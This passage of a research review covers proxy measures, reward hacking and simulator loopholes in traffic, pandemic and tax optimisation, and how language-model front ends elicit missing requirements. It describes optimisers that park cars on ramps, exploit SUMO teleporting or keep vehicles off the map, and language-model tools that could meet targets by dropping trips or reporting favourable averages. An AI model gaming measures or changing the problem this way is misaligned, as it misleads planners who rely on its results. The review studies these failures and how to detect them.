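In five of the nine cases, larger networks got a lower true reward. In four of those the reward fell abruptly, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition. Networks above a certain size made cars park on the ramp instead of merging. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this.

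Capabilities other than size also mattered. When the network could control acceleration more finely, its proxy score stayed about the same while its true reward fell. More testing in the simulated population gave the network better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In River Raid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

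Greater capability helps when the measure roughly matches the true goal, as it did with the other River Raid proxy. This proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they earned more points for passing checkpoints.

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as developers spent more on training. But their networks were tiny. The merging policy they treated as trustworthy had a single hidden layer of four units. Their results are better evidence that a measure can stop working without warning than of when this will happen in a larger system.

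A mathematical program like the school transport plan may have no such threshold. A solver that finds the exact optimum pushes the measure as far as the constraints allow, so a flaw in the measure can affect even the first answer.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could spot the bad policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compare a new policy's actions with those a trusted policy would have taken in the same situations. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the merging task with mean speed as the proxy, three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent. On the pandemic task without political cost, they scored 45, 60 and 88 per cent. The detector that did best on both fell to 57 per cent when the proxy measured speed only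 near the merge. The first test included only 23 policies and the second 13, so these figures are rough, but no detector was reliable across the tasks.

### Why not use the right measure?

The obvious way to fix the blocked ramp is to reward short commutes directly, and this works in the simulator. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the task, a network trained on the true reward scored −930, compared with −2,280 for human-like driving. Limiting how long a car may wait would probably help too, although Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints only move the difficulty to choosing the right constraints.

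The right measure may be unavailable during training or too hard to learn from. Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, found an example of the second problem. They wanted traffic signals that minimise CO2 emissions at a single junction simulated in SUMO. Every five seconds, a neural network chose which direction got a green light, based on the cars' positions and speeds. They compared several hand-written rewards and calculated the CO2 with SUMO's default emission model.

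| Reward based on | Rank correlation with emissions | Emissions after training |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions | −1.00 | Fell at first, then stuck at a high level |
| Average speed | −0.83 | Fairly low |
| Queue length | −0.36 | Fell somewhat, then stuck |
| Braking | +0.51 | No reduction |
| Queue length and braking | −0.89 | Lowest of the five |

A correlation of −1 means that emissions always fell when the reward rose. The CO2 reward has this correlation by definition, yet it trained a worse controller than the average-speed reward did. The network stopped improving after the first simulated hour. Schumacher and colleagues note that emissions depend on many things the signals do not control. They also suggest that the target was too easy to learn at first, so the network settled early on a mediocre policy.

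Braking had the opposite fault. The network did learn to reduce it, but emissions rose as it did so. This may be because a car standing at a red light does not brake, but its engine keeps running.

Neither queue length nor braking worked well alone, but together they worked best, and equal weights gave the lowest emissions in both steady and varying traffic. But when Schumacher and colleagues combined queue length with speed, the result was good only if queue length had a weight of zero or close to it. They could not predict which mixtures would work from how each measure did alone. This matters for a tool like TrafficSimAgent, whose signal reward is also a mixture of reasonable measures. Only a test against the outcome the user cares about can show whether the mixture is reasonable too.

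The study covers one junction and one learning algorithm, and in the tests of different weights each network trained for only about 30 simulated hours. It therefore does not prove that CO2 is always a bad reward, and a longer run or another algorithm might have made it work. Even if CO2 is a poor measure for training, it is the right one for judging the result. A planner could train the signals on queues and braking, then choose between the finished controllers by their emissions.

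### Staying close to a trusted policy

If the true aim cannot go into the reward, another approach is to limit how far the optimiser can depart from behaviour that people already accept. Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. For example, when people drive normally, high average speeds go with short commutes. This stops being true when cars park on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

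They therefore define a proxy relative to a trusted policy, such as human-like driving. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward, with correlation r, across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the trusted policy. This definition excludes results that are merely mediocre, and bad results from a measure that was never related to the aim.

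The definition also helps explain an apparent conflict with the 2022 results, since the same measure can be a good proxy for one kind of behaviour and a bad one for another. Pan and colleagues found that mean speed correlated negatively with the true reward on the merging task, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation. Pan and colleagues compared totals from whole runs of their own networks, some of them barely trained, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving.

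Their remedy repeats the following steps:

1. Run the trusted policy and the new policy in the simulator, and record the situations and actions that occur under each.
2. Train a second network to tell which of the two policies a recorded moment came from. Its output gives an estimate of how much more common that moment is under the new policy.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward for moments that are much more common under the new policy.
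4. Train the new policy on the adjusted reward.

If human-like drivers stand still on the ramp in 1 moment out of 1,000, and the new policy does so in 200, the ratio is 200 and the penalty is heavy. The full objective is:

proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here χ² is the average of (ratio − 1) over the moments that occur under the new policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. If the two policies behave identically, χ² is zero. The penalty shrinks as r approaches 1, because a more reliable proxy needs less constraint.

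The penalty applies to situations as well as actions because small differences in actions can lead to very different situations. In the insulin task, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. If only actions were compared, the two policies would look similar.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several versions of the penalty at different strengths. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best version for each task.

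| Policy | Merging traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2,280 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy with the best penalty | −1,150 | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, the merging policy scored about 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the best penalty, it did better than human-like driving and closed about 84 per cent of the gap between the trusted policy and the one trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it closed only about 21 per cent of the gap. The penalty prevented a disaster there, but it gave the network no information about political cost, which the proxy did not include.

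These results make the penalty look somewhat better than it is. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that reward hacking would occur when there was no penalty, which is reasonable for testing a remedy but doesn't show how often one is needed. They also chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a real planner could not do. This choice matters a great deal. In the merging task, cutting the penalty to a quarter of its chosen strength lowered the score from −1,150 to −54,350.

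### Preparing for the worst plausible aim

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that the proxy is nearly right and consider the worst plausible true reward. They count a reward function as plausible if it has correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy, and many functions do. For each candidate policy, their method finds the plausible reward function that gives it the lowest score, then looks for the policy whose lowest score is highest.

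This sounds as if it would require a search through endless reward functions, but a formula gives the answer. Measure all gains over the trusted policy in standard deviations, and let p be the gain in the proxy. The true gain then has two parts:

true gain = r × p + √(1 − r²) × q

where q is the gain in whatever the proxy does not track. Nobody knows q, but it cannot be lower than −√(χ² − p²), because a policy that behaves much like the trusted one cannot do much worse on anything. Substituting that limit gives the worst case:

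r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

The table applies this to two invented policies with r = 0.8, alongside the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derive for their own method.

| Policy | Proxy gain, p | Distance, χ² | Worst true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst true gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly smoother merging | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.140 |
| Stopping on the ramp | 3.0 | 34 | −0.623 | −0.600 |

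On the proxy alone, stopping on the ramp looks more than seven times as good as smoother merging. In the worst case, stopping is worse than changing nothing, while smoother merging still helps slightly. The two methods give similar guarantees because they have much in common, but the newer formula is slightly more exact.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same merging and pandemic tasks. It had better worst-case scores than the earlier remedy on both, as expected, since it optimises the worst-case score. They claim only that it remains competitive on the researchers' own true reward. They also sampled 1,000 possible reward functions at each level of correlation and scored every policy on all of them. Their main method had the highest average score and the least variation on both tasks across a wide range of correlation levels.

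Some of the improvement comes from more careful training. Liu and colleagues found that the network in step 2 had received too little training in the original method, so policies could still reach situations that the trusted policy never produced. Training it for longer also improved the earlier remedy, but raised total training time from about 5 to 10 hours for traffic and from 14 to 19 hours for the pandemic.

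They also tried a variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. This variant shows which weights would hurt a policy most, so a planner can see where the measure is vulnerable. But it did less well when the true reward contained quantities that were absent from training. This is a serious limitation, because the pandemic proxy failed by leaving something out.

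Both remedies need a trusted policy that can run in the simulator, and they keep the new policy near the situations that the trusted policy has already produced. This rules out many bad surprises, but also any good solution that looks very different from current practice. Both remedies also rely on an accurate simulator, since a flaw in its rules would distort the true reward too.

The correlation r is harder to supply because calculating it requires the true reward, which is unavailable. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept those with the best worst-case results, which were 0.3 for traffic and 0.7 for the pandemic. The method can run with these values, but the search does not show that they match the real correlations. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward is lower than r, the guarantee no longer holds.

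A city with years of traffic signal data could meet these conditions better than a government facing a new disease. It could run its existing timings in the simulator, ask people to rate a sample of the results, and compare their ratings with the proxy. An official who types one sentence about school buses provides no comparable evidence. Last year's bus plan could serve as the trusted policy, but someone would still have to judge how well low cost had tracked what the town wanted from the plan.

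## The view that the simulator itself can be exploited

Even a measure that matches what the planner wants is only as accurate as the simulator that computes it. Every simulator overrates some plans and underrates others. When a person simulates a single plan, the error can go either way, but an optimiser that simulates many plans and keeps the one with the best score will tend to keep one that the simulator overrates.

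Suppose 100 signal plans are exactly as good as the current one, and the simulator's estimate of each plan's effect on delay has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the best-looking plan will typically appear to cut delay by about 12.5 per cent. With only seven plans, the apparent cut would still be nearly 7 per cent. Repeating the runs with different random traffic would average out the random errors, but not an error that recurs in every run, such as one caused by a rule that frees stuck cars too easily.

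A language front end can make this worse by hiding the settings that matter. Du and colleagues describe an earlier front end, Chat-SUMO, which accepts requests like "I want to see traffic in Albany". That request doesn't specify how long a car may stand still before the software moves it, or whether a driver who never gets onto the map counts as delayed, and the user may not know that these settings exist. A specialist who prepares the files by hand is more likely to come across them, although specialists often keep the defaults too. Nobody seems to have measured how much difference this makes.

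### What SUMO does with a stuck vehicle

In a traffic simulation, a few blocked cars can bring a whole network to a halt. The cause may be real congestion, but it may also be a missing turn lane on the map, or two simulated cars that each block the other's lane change. To keep the simulation moving, SUMO "teleports" vehicles that have been stuck for too long. SUMO's documentation describes the process:

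1. When a vehicle is first in line at a junction and its speed stays below 0.1 metres per second, SUMO counts its waiting time. The count returns to zero if the vehicle moves faster.
2. When the wait passes a threshold, 300 seconds by default, SUMO treats the vehicle as gridlocked and takes it off the road.
3. If the next road on its route has room, the vehicle reappears there immediately.
4. If not, SUMO holds it outside the network, where it is invisible, and moves it along its route at the average speed of each road until there is room to put it back.
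5. If it reaches the end of its route this way, SUMO removes it from the simulation.

By default, SUMO also teleports the rear vehicle after a collision. It prints a warning for each teleport, and users can change the threshold for gridlock teleports or switch them off.

Because the count starts only when a vehicle reaches the front, a completely blocked lane loses about 12 vehicles an hour. An optimiser could exploit this by never giving a side street a green light. The main road would then have all the green time, and up to 12 drivers an hour from each side-street lane would still get past the junction in the simulation, though in reality they would be stuck.

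SUMO's developers have only informal advice on how much teleporting is acceptable. In *Teleporting Vehicle*, a 2021 exchange on the SUMO mailing list, a user asked for studies that set a limit. A developer knew of none, but said the team's rule of thumb was to tolerate teleports in large simulations if they affect less than 0.1 per cent of total traffic. In a simulation with 4,000 trips, that means fewer than four vehicles.

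Researchers choose different settings for stuck vehicles. *InTAS* (2020), a SUMO model of the German city of Ingolstadt, keeps the 300-second default for teleporting and also lets vehicles continue after 15 seconds when another vehicle blocks a junction. *On Urban Traffic Flow Benefits of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets the teleporting threshold at 3,601 seconds in a 3,600-second simulation, so no vehicle can wait long enough to be teleported. But it also discards vehicles that cannot enter at their planned time, so vehicles can still disappear from its results.

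### Which trips count

As with the blocked ramp, an average that leaves out stuck drivers can make the worse of two plans look better. In an invented example, 100 people set out under each plan. Under plan A, all 100 arrive, taking 12 minutes on average. Under plan B, 90 arrive, taking 10 minutes on average, and the other 10 are still stuck when the simulation ends after an hour.

| How the average is calculated | Plan A | Plan B |
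|---|---|---|
| Completed trips only | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Everyone, with 60 minutes for each stuck driver | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |

Reporting the number of completed trips as well would expose the problem here, but not if SUMO teleported the stuck drivers. If each of them then arrived after 18 minutes, plan B would match plan A with 100 completed trips and beat it with an average time of 10.8 minutes. Only the number of teleports, 10 per cent of all traffic, would show that something was wrong.

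Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) count delay more carefully in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*. They tested signal controllers in SUMO, without a language front end, on a network from Ingolstadt where simulated incidents blocked some lanes. Their main measure counts each driver's delay from the planned departure time, so drivers who cannot enter the network accumulate delay until the test ends. They also calculate an average for only the vehicles that entered, and warn that a controller can improve this average under heavy demand by letting in fewer vehicles.

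Nguyen and colleagues tested two versions of a controller called MaxPressure. Every ten seconds, it gives a green light to the traffic with the greatest difference between the queue before the junction and the queue after it. The standard version counts only queues in the lanes near the stop line, while the other also counts vehicles waiting farther back.

| Average per run, out of 4,240 planned trips | Standard MaxPressure | Version that also counts queues farther back |
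|---|---|---|
| Finished | 3,805 | 3,890 |
| Still on the road at the end | 242 | 335 |
| Never entered | 193 | 15 |
| Average travel time from planned departure | 309.5 seconds | 268.2 seconds |

A planner who counted only the cars left on the road would prefer the standard version, even though it completed fewer trips and left nearly 200 drivers outside the map.

MaxPressure follows a fixed rule, so its result does not show an optimiser finding a loophole. Nguyen and colleagues' own controller does search for the signal sequence with the lowest predicted queues and waiting times. It left 174 vehicles outside when it had no data on queues farther back, and 12 when it had that data. This fits the idea that an optimiser neglects whatever is not counted, but a lack of data on those queues would also make them harder to serve.

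Teleporting still affects the results when every vehicle is counted. Nguyen and colleagues include teleported vehicles in their figures with their full travel time, but they point out that teleporting clears jams a controller has caused, which tends to favour the controllers with the most teleports.

### A policy that kept cars off the map

In at least one published case, an optimiser benefited from the way a simulator handles vehicles waiting to enter. Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, trained a neural network to control some of the cars on a simulated motorway with a merging ramp. They used SUMO and hand-written rewards, with no language front end.

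The simulation was set to send 2,200 vehicles an hour onto the road, but SUMO can insert a vehicle only where there is space. A controlled car that slows down just after entering therefore keeps others out. The vehicles waiting to enter do not count towards average speed, and those already on the road have more room to accelerate. Cui and colleagues trained the network with different rewards and tested each policy in 100 simulations.

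| Policy | Entered per hour | Left per hour | Average speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like driving | 1,725 | 1,558 | 7.27 |
| Trained on average speed | 1,408 | 1,379 | 19.34 |
| Trained on vehicles leaving the road | 1,865 | 1,804 | 16.21 |

The policy rewarded for average speed made traffic more than two and a half times as fast, but about 11 per cent fewer vehicles got through than with human-like driving. More than a third of the planned traffic never entered the road. Rewarding the number of vehicles that leave the road fixed this, because keeping vehicles out eventually reduces the number that leave.

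This is partly a case of a poor measure, like the cars that stopped on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' study. The simulator also contributed, because its road starts at the edge of the map, so the cars kept out are not on any road. On a real motorway, they would queue behind the others and be visible on camera or from a helicopter.

Average speed could still be misleading even with a better reward. Cui and colleagues also simulated a roughly ten-kilometre model of Interstate 696 in Michigan. A network that controlled up to 30 cars along the whole road, and was rewarded for vehicles leaving, let in only 562 vehicles an hour, compared with 2,185 for human-like driving. Of the seven results in that test, the network's had the lowest outflow but the highest average speed. Cui and colleagues attribute the network's failure to the difficulty of learning on such a long road.

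No comparable case seems to have been published for teleporting. An optimiser could learn to trigger teleports under the rules, but there is no evidence that one has.

### Good results that depend on one simulator

A controller can also do well in a simulator by adapting to conditions that do not hold elsewhere, without exploiting any particular rule. In *Sim2Signal*, Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained signal controllers in one simulated environment and tested them in a second that stood in for the real world. Their setup had no language front end.

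They first adjusted the two environments so that the same controller performed about equally well in both, then changed one thing at a time in the second. Depending on the test, detectors gave noisy readings or failed, signals responded 20 to 60 seconds late, rules restricted the order of the lights, vehicles behaved as they would in rain or snow, or the objective changed. Across 10 road networks and 33 settings, every type of change made the controllers perform worse, and delayed signals had the largest effect.

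Rafi and colleagues also tested 18 remedies. Most of those for delayed signals or restricted light sequences worked reliably, particularly those that predicted the traffic at the moment the signal changed. For the other problems, a remedy that helped on one network could do harm on another.

These results show that a good score in one simulator may not hold under different conditions. A controller can do badly in snow just because it has never encountered any, so the results do not measure how often optimisers exploit simulators. Since the "real world" here was another simulation, the size of the losses on actual streets is unknown.

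The choice of simulator affects the result even when no controller is being trained. *LibSignal* (2022) warns that the same traffic signal methods can score differently in different simulators. It also finds that a common shortcut for estimating delay, based on how far vehicles' speeds fall below the speed limit, does not reflect the actual delay.

### How SimTIO limits the search

One way to make exploitation harder is to restrict what the language model can change and what counts as an improvement. Li and Ke (2026), in *SimTIO*, describe a system from September 2026 that does both. SimTIO is not a full language front end, because it takes a road network, a file of trips and simulation settings instead of a request in ordinary words. A language model helps with the search, in these steps:

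1. SimTIO simulates the city without any changes. It scores each stretch of road on speed, crowding, lost time and waiting time, and lists the ten worst. The list then stays fixed.
2. An ordinary program randomly chooses up to three starting proposals, one of each type. One changes the timing of a signal. Another lowers a speed limit, closes a road or makes it one-way. The third sends some or all of the drivers on a busy road another way.
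3. SUMO simulates each proposal. For up to two of the best, the program lists every permitted change to a single setting. The language model reads the simulation results and picks one change from each list. It cannot add a road, a number or a new type of change.
4. The program combines promising proposals into pairs and simulates up to two of these, because two changes that work separately may interfere with each other.
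5. Among the plans that meet all the limits below, the program picks the one with the least lost time on the ten listed roads.

| Measure | Limit, compared with the unchanged city |
|---|---|
| Lost time on the ten listed roads | At least 1 per cent lower |
| Average delay across the network | At most 1 per cent higher |
| Lost time on neighbouring roads | At most 5 per cent higher |
| Share of planned trips completed | No lower |
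| Number of teleports | No higher |
| Trips, origins and destinations | Unchanged |

If no plan meets these limits, meaning every change looks useless or harmful, SimTIO leaves the city as it is. Li and Ke call this fallback a "no-operation guard".

The limits block several of the tricks described above. They prevent a plan from looking better just because difficult trips have disappeared or SUMO has teleported more vehicles. But the teleport limit is relative to the unchanged city. If that city already has 50 teleports, a new plan can have 50 too, which is far above the developers' rule of thumb for a simulation of this size.

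Fixing the list of roads stops a plan from changing which roads count, but the plan can still improve its score by pushing traffic off the ten listed roads. Li and Ke are therefore only partly right that a fixed list prevents a plan from looking good just because it moves congestion elsewhere. The limits on neighbouring roads and total delay restrict this, but they leave some slack. In the simulated Manhattan network, a plan that raised average delay by 1 per cent would add about 98 minutes of delay across the 2,400 trips and still be acceptable.

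### What the SimTIO tests found

Li and Ke tested SimTIO on road networks from Albany, Troy, Ann Arbor, Los Angeles and Manhattan, with three sets of randomly generated trips for each. They compared it with random search and with a fixed rule that targets the worst bottleneck. All three methods could simulate at most seven proposals per case and had to meet the same limits.

| Method | Cases with an acceptable improvement | Reduction in lost time on the ten roads | Reduction in delay across the network |
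|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 13 of 15 | 9.18% | 2.78% |
| Random search | 11 of 15 | 9.00% | 3.03% |
| Fixed rule | 12 of 15 | 9.60% | 2.69% |

The language model found an acceptable plan slightly more often, but the differences in lost time on the ten roads could be due to chance. Case by case, it beat random search six times, tied six and lost three. It beat the fixed rule six times and lost to it nine times. The benefit also depended heavily on the city, with lost time on the listed roads falling by 21 per cent in Manhattan but only 2 per cent in Albany.

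The limits probably mattered more than the language model. In the tests with the language model, only 35 per cent of the simulated proposals met every limit and achieved the required improvement. None of the winning plans rerouted drivers, closed a road or made it one-way. Li and Ke explain that proposals to do so increased delay across the network, moved congestion to nearby roads or failed to preserve the planned trips. An adviser that suggested changes without simulating them could easily have recommended one.

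However, the tests do not show how much exploitation the limits prevented, because Li and Ke did not run the same search without them. The throughput limit may have had little effect, since each simulation continued until every vehicle arrived.

The reported improvements are also likely to be somewhat too high. SimTIO chooses the best of several plans and reports that plan's result from the same simulation it used to make the choice. Li and Ke describe no test of the chosen plans on fresh traffic. The bias should be modest because there are at most seven proposals, and it affects all three methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual percentages.

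A bigger limitation is that SUMO calculates every quantity in the table of limits. If SUMO incorrectly models how drivers respond to a lower speed limit, its figures for the bottleneck, the neighbouring roads and total delay can all be wrong. Li and Ke did not match the trips to real traffic counts, and they say practical use would need local data and a review by the traffic authority.

### Tools that could change the question

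A language model with more freedom than SimTIO's could meet a target by changing the problem. Asked to cut average delay by 20 per cent, it could remove some trips, add a lane to the map or report a more favourable average. Some existing front ends have enough access to do this. SUMO-MCP changes settings to get past errors, and TrafficSimAgent's language models choose how many people travel.

There does not seem to be a published case of a language-driven traffic tool doing any of this to meet a goal. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because studies of these tools mostly check whether they complete a task and might not detect such behaviour.

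Liu and colleagues considered a related problem in designing SimSkill, which sets its own practice tasks in SUMO. It could keep succeeding at similar tasks without learning anything new, so they made it favour tasks that are novel, varied and increasingly difficult. A separate language-model agent checks each attempt. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the files are valid, the simulation ran, the output is not empty, the result can be repeated, the task's conditions were met, and the reported figures match the files.

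These checks could catch an invented figure, but they might not catch a simulation with a thousand missing trips unless the task specified the expected number of trips. SimTIO's simple comparison of the trip files before and after a change would always catch the missing trips.

### Taxes and other policies

There is less evidence for other kinds of policy. Governments and researchers use tax-benefit simulators to estimate who would gain or lose from a reform. Research on language front ends to established simulators of this kind is hard to find, and no documented case of an unwanted result has been found. The pandemic simulations described earlier used hand-written rewards and had no language front end.

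Researchers have instead used language models to set taxes in simulated economies. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one language model sets the tax rates, while others play taxpayers with different backgrounds. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model to design taxes, and reports more equality without much loss of productivity.

A planner like this could exploit the way the simulated economy works, although no such failure has been reported. In *LLM Economist*, people's skills never change, and people adjust how much they work immediately within each tax year. A tax that discouraged people from training for better jobs would therefore do no long-term harm in the simulation, but it could do a lot in a real country.

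*LLM Economist* reports one outcome that many people would not want, in which a majority exploits the minority. The paper presents this as a sign that the simulation reproduces real political behaviour. That may be right, but the simulation has only 100 people and the paper does not compare it with an actual vote, so it is hard to tell whether the result is realistic or a product of the simulation's own rules.

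## The view that the request is incomplete

Even with a faithful formulation, a sensible measure and an accurate simulator, a tool can produce an unwanted plan if the person never said, or never decided, what they wanted. Their request is then underspecified, meaning it leaves open something that would change the right answer.

The school request had a gap like this. The official did not say how many trips a vehicle can make, and the front end set the number to one. If each vehicle could make two trips for the same daily cost, ten vans with ten drivers could carry all 240 pupils for 900 a day instead of 1,950. A better solver or a more careful translation of the official's words would not find this plan, because the number of trips is missing from the request and somebody has to ask for it.

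Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) argue in *Let's Have a Conversation* that the hardest part of using optimisation in practice is often working out which problem to solve. Specialists have usually done this through meetings, prototypes and repeated revisions. A front end that turns one message straight into a formulation skips that work.

### What "reduce congestion" leaves open

Jeong and colleagues give "reduce congestion" as an example of the incomplete goals that planners and officials bring to a simulator. A hypothetical junction shows how much that goal leaves unspecified.

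In the morning peak hour, 1,000 cars use the main road, while 300 cars and 20 buses use the side street. Each car carries one person and each bus carries 40. Plan A gives the main road more green time, which saves each vehicle there one minute but delays each vehicle on the side street by two minutes. Plan B gives the side street more green time, which saves each vehicle there one minute but delays each vehicle on the main road by half a minute. In the evening, the main road has 600 cars, and the side street has 500 cars and the same 20 buses.

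| What the planner might mean | Plan A | Plan B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less total delay for vehicles, morning | 360 minutes saved | 180 minutes lost | A |
| Less total delay for people, morning | 1,200 minutes lost | 600 minutes saved | B |
| Less total delay for vehicles, evening | 440 minutes lost | 220 minutes saved | B |
| Faster trips for main-road drivers | 1 minute saved | Half a minute lost | A |
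| Faster trips for bus passengers | 2 minutes lost | 1 minute saved | B |
| Less delay, but nobody loses over a minute | Not allowed | Allowed | B |
| Less delay, but nobody loses any time | Not allowed | Not allowed | Neither |

Every row is a reasonable reading of "reduce congestion". A front end could choose any of them, encode it perfectly and report a correct result.

The answer also depends on the area measured. When Jeong and colleagues simulated the lane closure near Gangnam Station, average occupancy around Gangnam-daero, a nearby main road, rose from 58.95 to 67.92 per cent, an increase of about 15 per cent. Traffic density across the whole network rose by less than 3 per cent. A shopkeeper near the works and an official responsible for the whole district could both ask how the closure affects congestion, but they would need different answers.

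The planner may know which row of the table she meant but not have said so. Or she may never have compared a bus passenger's time with a driver's, and not realise that she cares about this until she sees what Plan A does to the buses. Asking her a question is enough to bring out a preference she already has, but she may need to see a draft plan before she can form a new preference. Sometimes the choice is not hers alone, because the drivers and the bus passengers want different plans.

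This explanation can be stretched to cover almost any failure. The poor measure explains why the cars parked on the ramp better than an incomplete request does. The planner didn't ask for every car to leave the ramp eventually, but nobody would want cars to wait there for ever, so asking her would reveal nothing. Incompleteness explains more when sensible people would answer the missing question differently, as they would about buses and cars.

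### Testing whether language models ask

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, measured how well language models find out what is missing before they write a formulation. They call a request complete if every plausible way to fill its gaps leads to the same formulation:

number of different formulations among the plausible completions = 1

The school request fails this test because one trip per vehicle gives 60b + 12v ≥ 240 and two trips give 120b + 24v ≥ 240. Most short requests would fail it. Some failures are harmless because the gap changes the formulation but not the answer, as with the missing driver limit in a town with 25 drivers.

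To create requests with known gaps, Ge and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They took a complete description of an optimisation task and split it into single facts.
2. They kept the business setting and the numbers visible, so only facts about the objective, the constraints and the modelling assumptions could be hidden.
3. They also kept any fact that the visible information already settled. For example, 15,000 available production hours are plainly an upper limit. But demand for 1,000 units does not settle whether some deliveries may be late.
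4. A fixed random procedure hid about half of the remaining facts.

This produced 100 incomplete requests with 178 hidden facts. Ge and colleagues rated 75 of these facts as capable of changing the problem itself, such as whether a delivery route must return to its starting point. They rated another 83 as important modelling conditions, such as whether unmet demand carries a penalty, and the other 20 as secondary.

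The language model under test received the incomplete request and had up to 20 turns to ask questions or declare that it was ready. A simulated user, also a language model, had the hidden facts but answered only what the tested model asked. A separate language model then identified which facts the questions had targeted. A vague question like "is there anything else I should know?" received no credit, even though it might work well with a real official.

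Ge and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, running each case five times. When they asked free-form questions, the models recovered every important fact in 47 to 58 per cent of runs, with Claude Opus 4.8 performing best. The models asked two to four questions on average.

They also made silent assumptions, treating unconfirmed facts as settled. With free-form questions, this happened 0.42 to 0.68 times per run. The count includes every unconfirmed fact the model relied on, so some of these assumptions may have been correct, but a user would still have had no chance to object to them.

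### More questions, and better ones

Ge and colleagues' own method, InterOPT, keeps a running list of gaps. At each turn, a language model looks for missing information of six kinds: objectives and trade-offs, the scope of the decision, operating constraints, time limits, relationships between parts of the problem, and whether each rule is strict or flexible. It adds at most three gaps to the list, then decides whether to continue. If it continues, it drafts three questions, each tied to an open gap, and chooses one to ask.

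The researchers compared InterOPT with several alternatives, using DeepSeek V4 Pro throughout. One alternative was the interview stage of ORPilot, an earlier system that questions users before it builds a model. In the multiple-choice tests, the user could pick one of three suggested answers or write their own.

| Method | Runs that recovered every important fact | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
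|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form questions, no special method | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Free-form questions, InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Free-form questions, ORPilot's interview | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Multiple choice, no special method | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice, InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT did best with multiple-choice questions, but it asked about four times as many as the plain version. With free-form questions, ORPilot's simpler interview beat InterOPT at almost the same cost.

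More questions do not guarantee a better result. Ge and colleagues tested a version of their method that skipped the stage comparing possible questions and based the conversation directly on the list of gaps. With free-form questions, this version asked 9.5 questions per run, about twice as many as the full method, but recovered every important fact in only 50.6 per cent of runs, although it made fewer silent assumptions.

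Stopping too early was a bigger problem. With free-form questions, InterOPT signalled that it was ready in nearly every run, and the judge found that it had stopped too soon in 203 of 500 runs (40.6 per cent). The list of gaps did not prevent this, because the model could stop with gaps still open, and the list could be empty simply because the model had not detected any.

The option to write an answer in the multiple-choice format also mattered. Of 1,129 multiple-choice answers that Ge and colleagues checked, 132 matched none of the three suggestions. When they removed that option, the simulated user had to choose the closest suggestion, and complete recovery fell from 50.6 to 44.7 per cent. A real planner who had not made up her mind might be even more likely to accept a suggestion that was nearly right.

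Hiding facts at random also differs somewhat from how people leave them out. Officials tend to omit what seems obvious to them. A language model will be able to infer some of this, such as that a town must hire a whole number of buses. Other omissions will be local knowledge, with nothing to prompt the model to generate a question about it. The simulated user also had a definite answer to every important question, while a real user might say that it depends.

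The experiment ended before any formulation was written or solved, so it shows how much missing information the questions recovered, but not how much the final plans would have improved.

### Seeing a plan before deciding

Drossman and colleagues did measure the final decision. They used a small version of a real planning problem in San Francisco, in which ten schools with 5,857 pupils must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. This allows 59,049 schedules. One language model worked with a solver to propose schedules, while another played a parent, principal or other stakeholder.

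Each simulated person had a private formula for judging a schedule, where lower is better:

α × largest group starting together + β × average change in start time − preferences for particular schools' times

The size of the largest group is a proxy for transport costs, because a district needs more buses when many pupils travel at once. A transport coordinator might have a high α, and a parent who dislikes disruption a high β. The simulated people could not reveal the formula and had to talk like a real parent or principal, who might say that early mornings are hard for the family.

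Across nearly 3,500 conversations, Drossman and colleagues found that simulated people who could respond to proposals reached their best possible schedule 65 per cent of the time. With a single exchange, they reached it 17 per cent of the time, even when they tried to provide all the relevant information at the start. Because the system was the same in both cases, this is strong evidence against relying on one message, at least for this problem.

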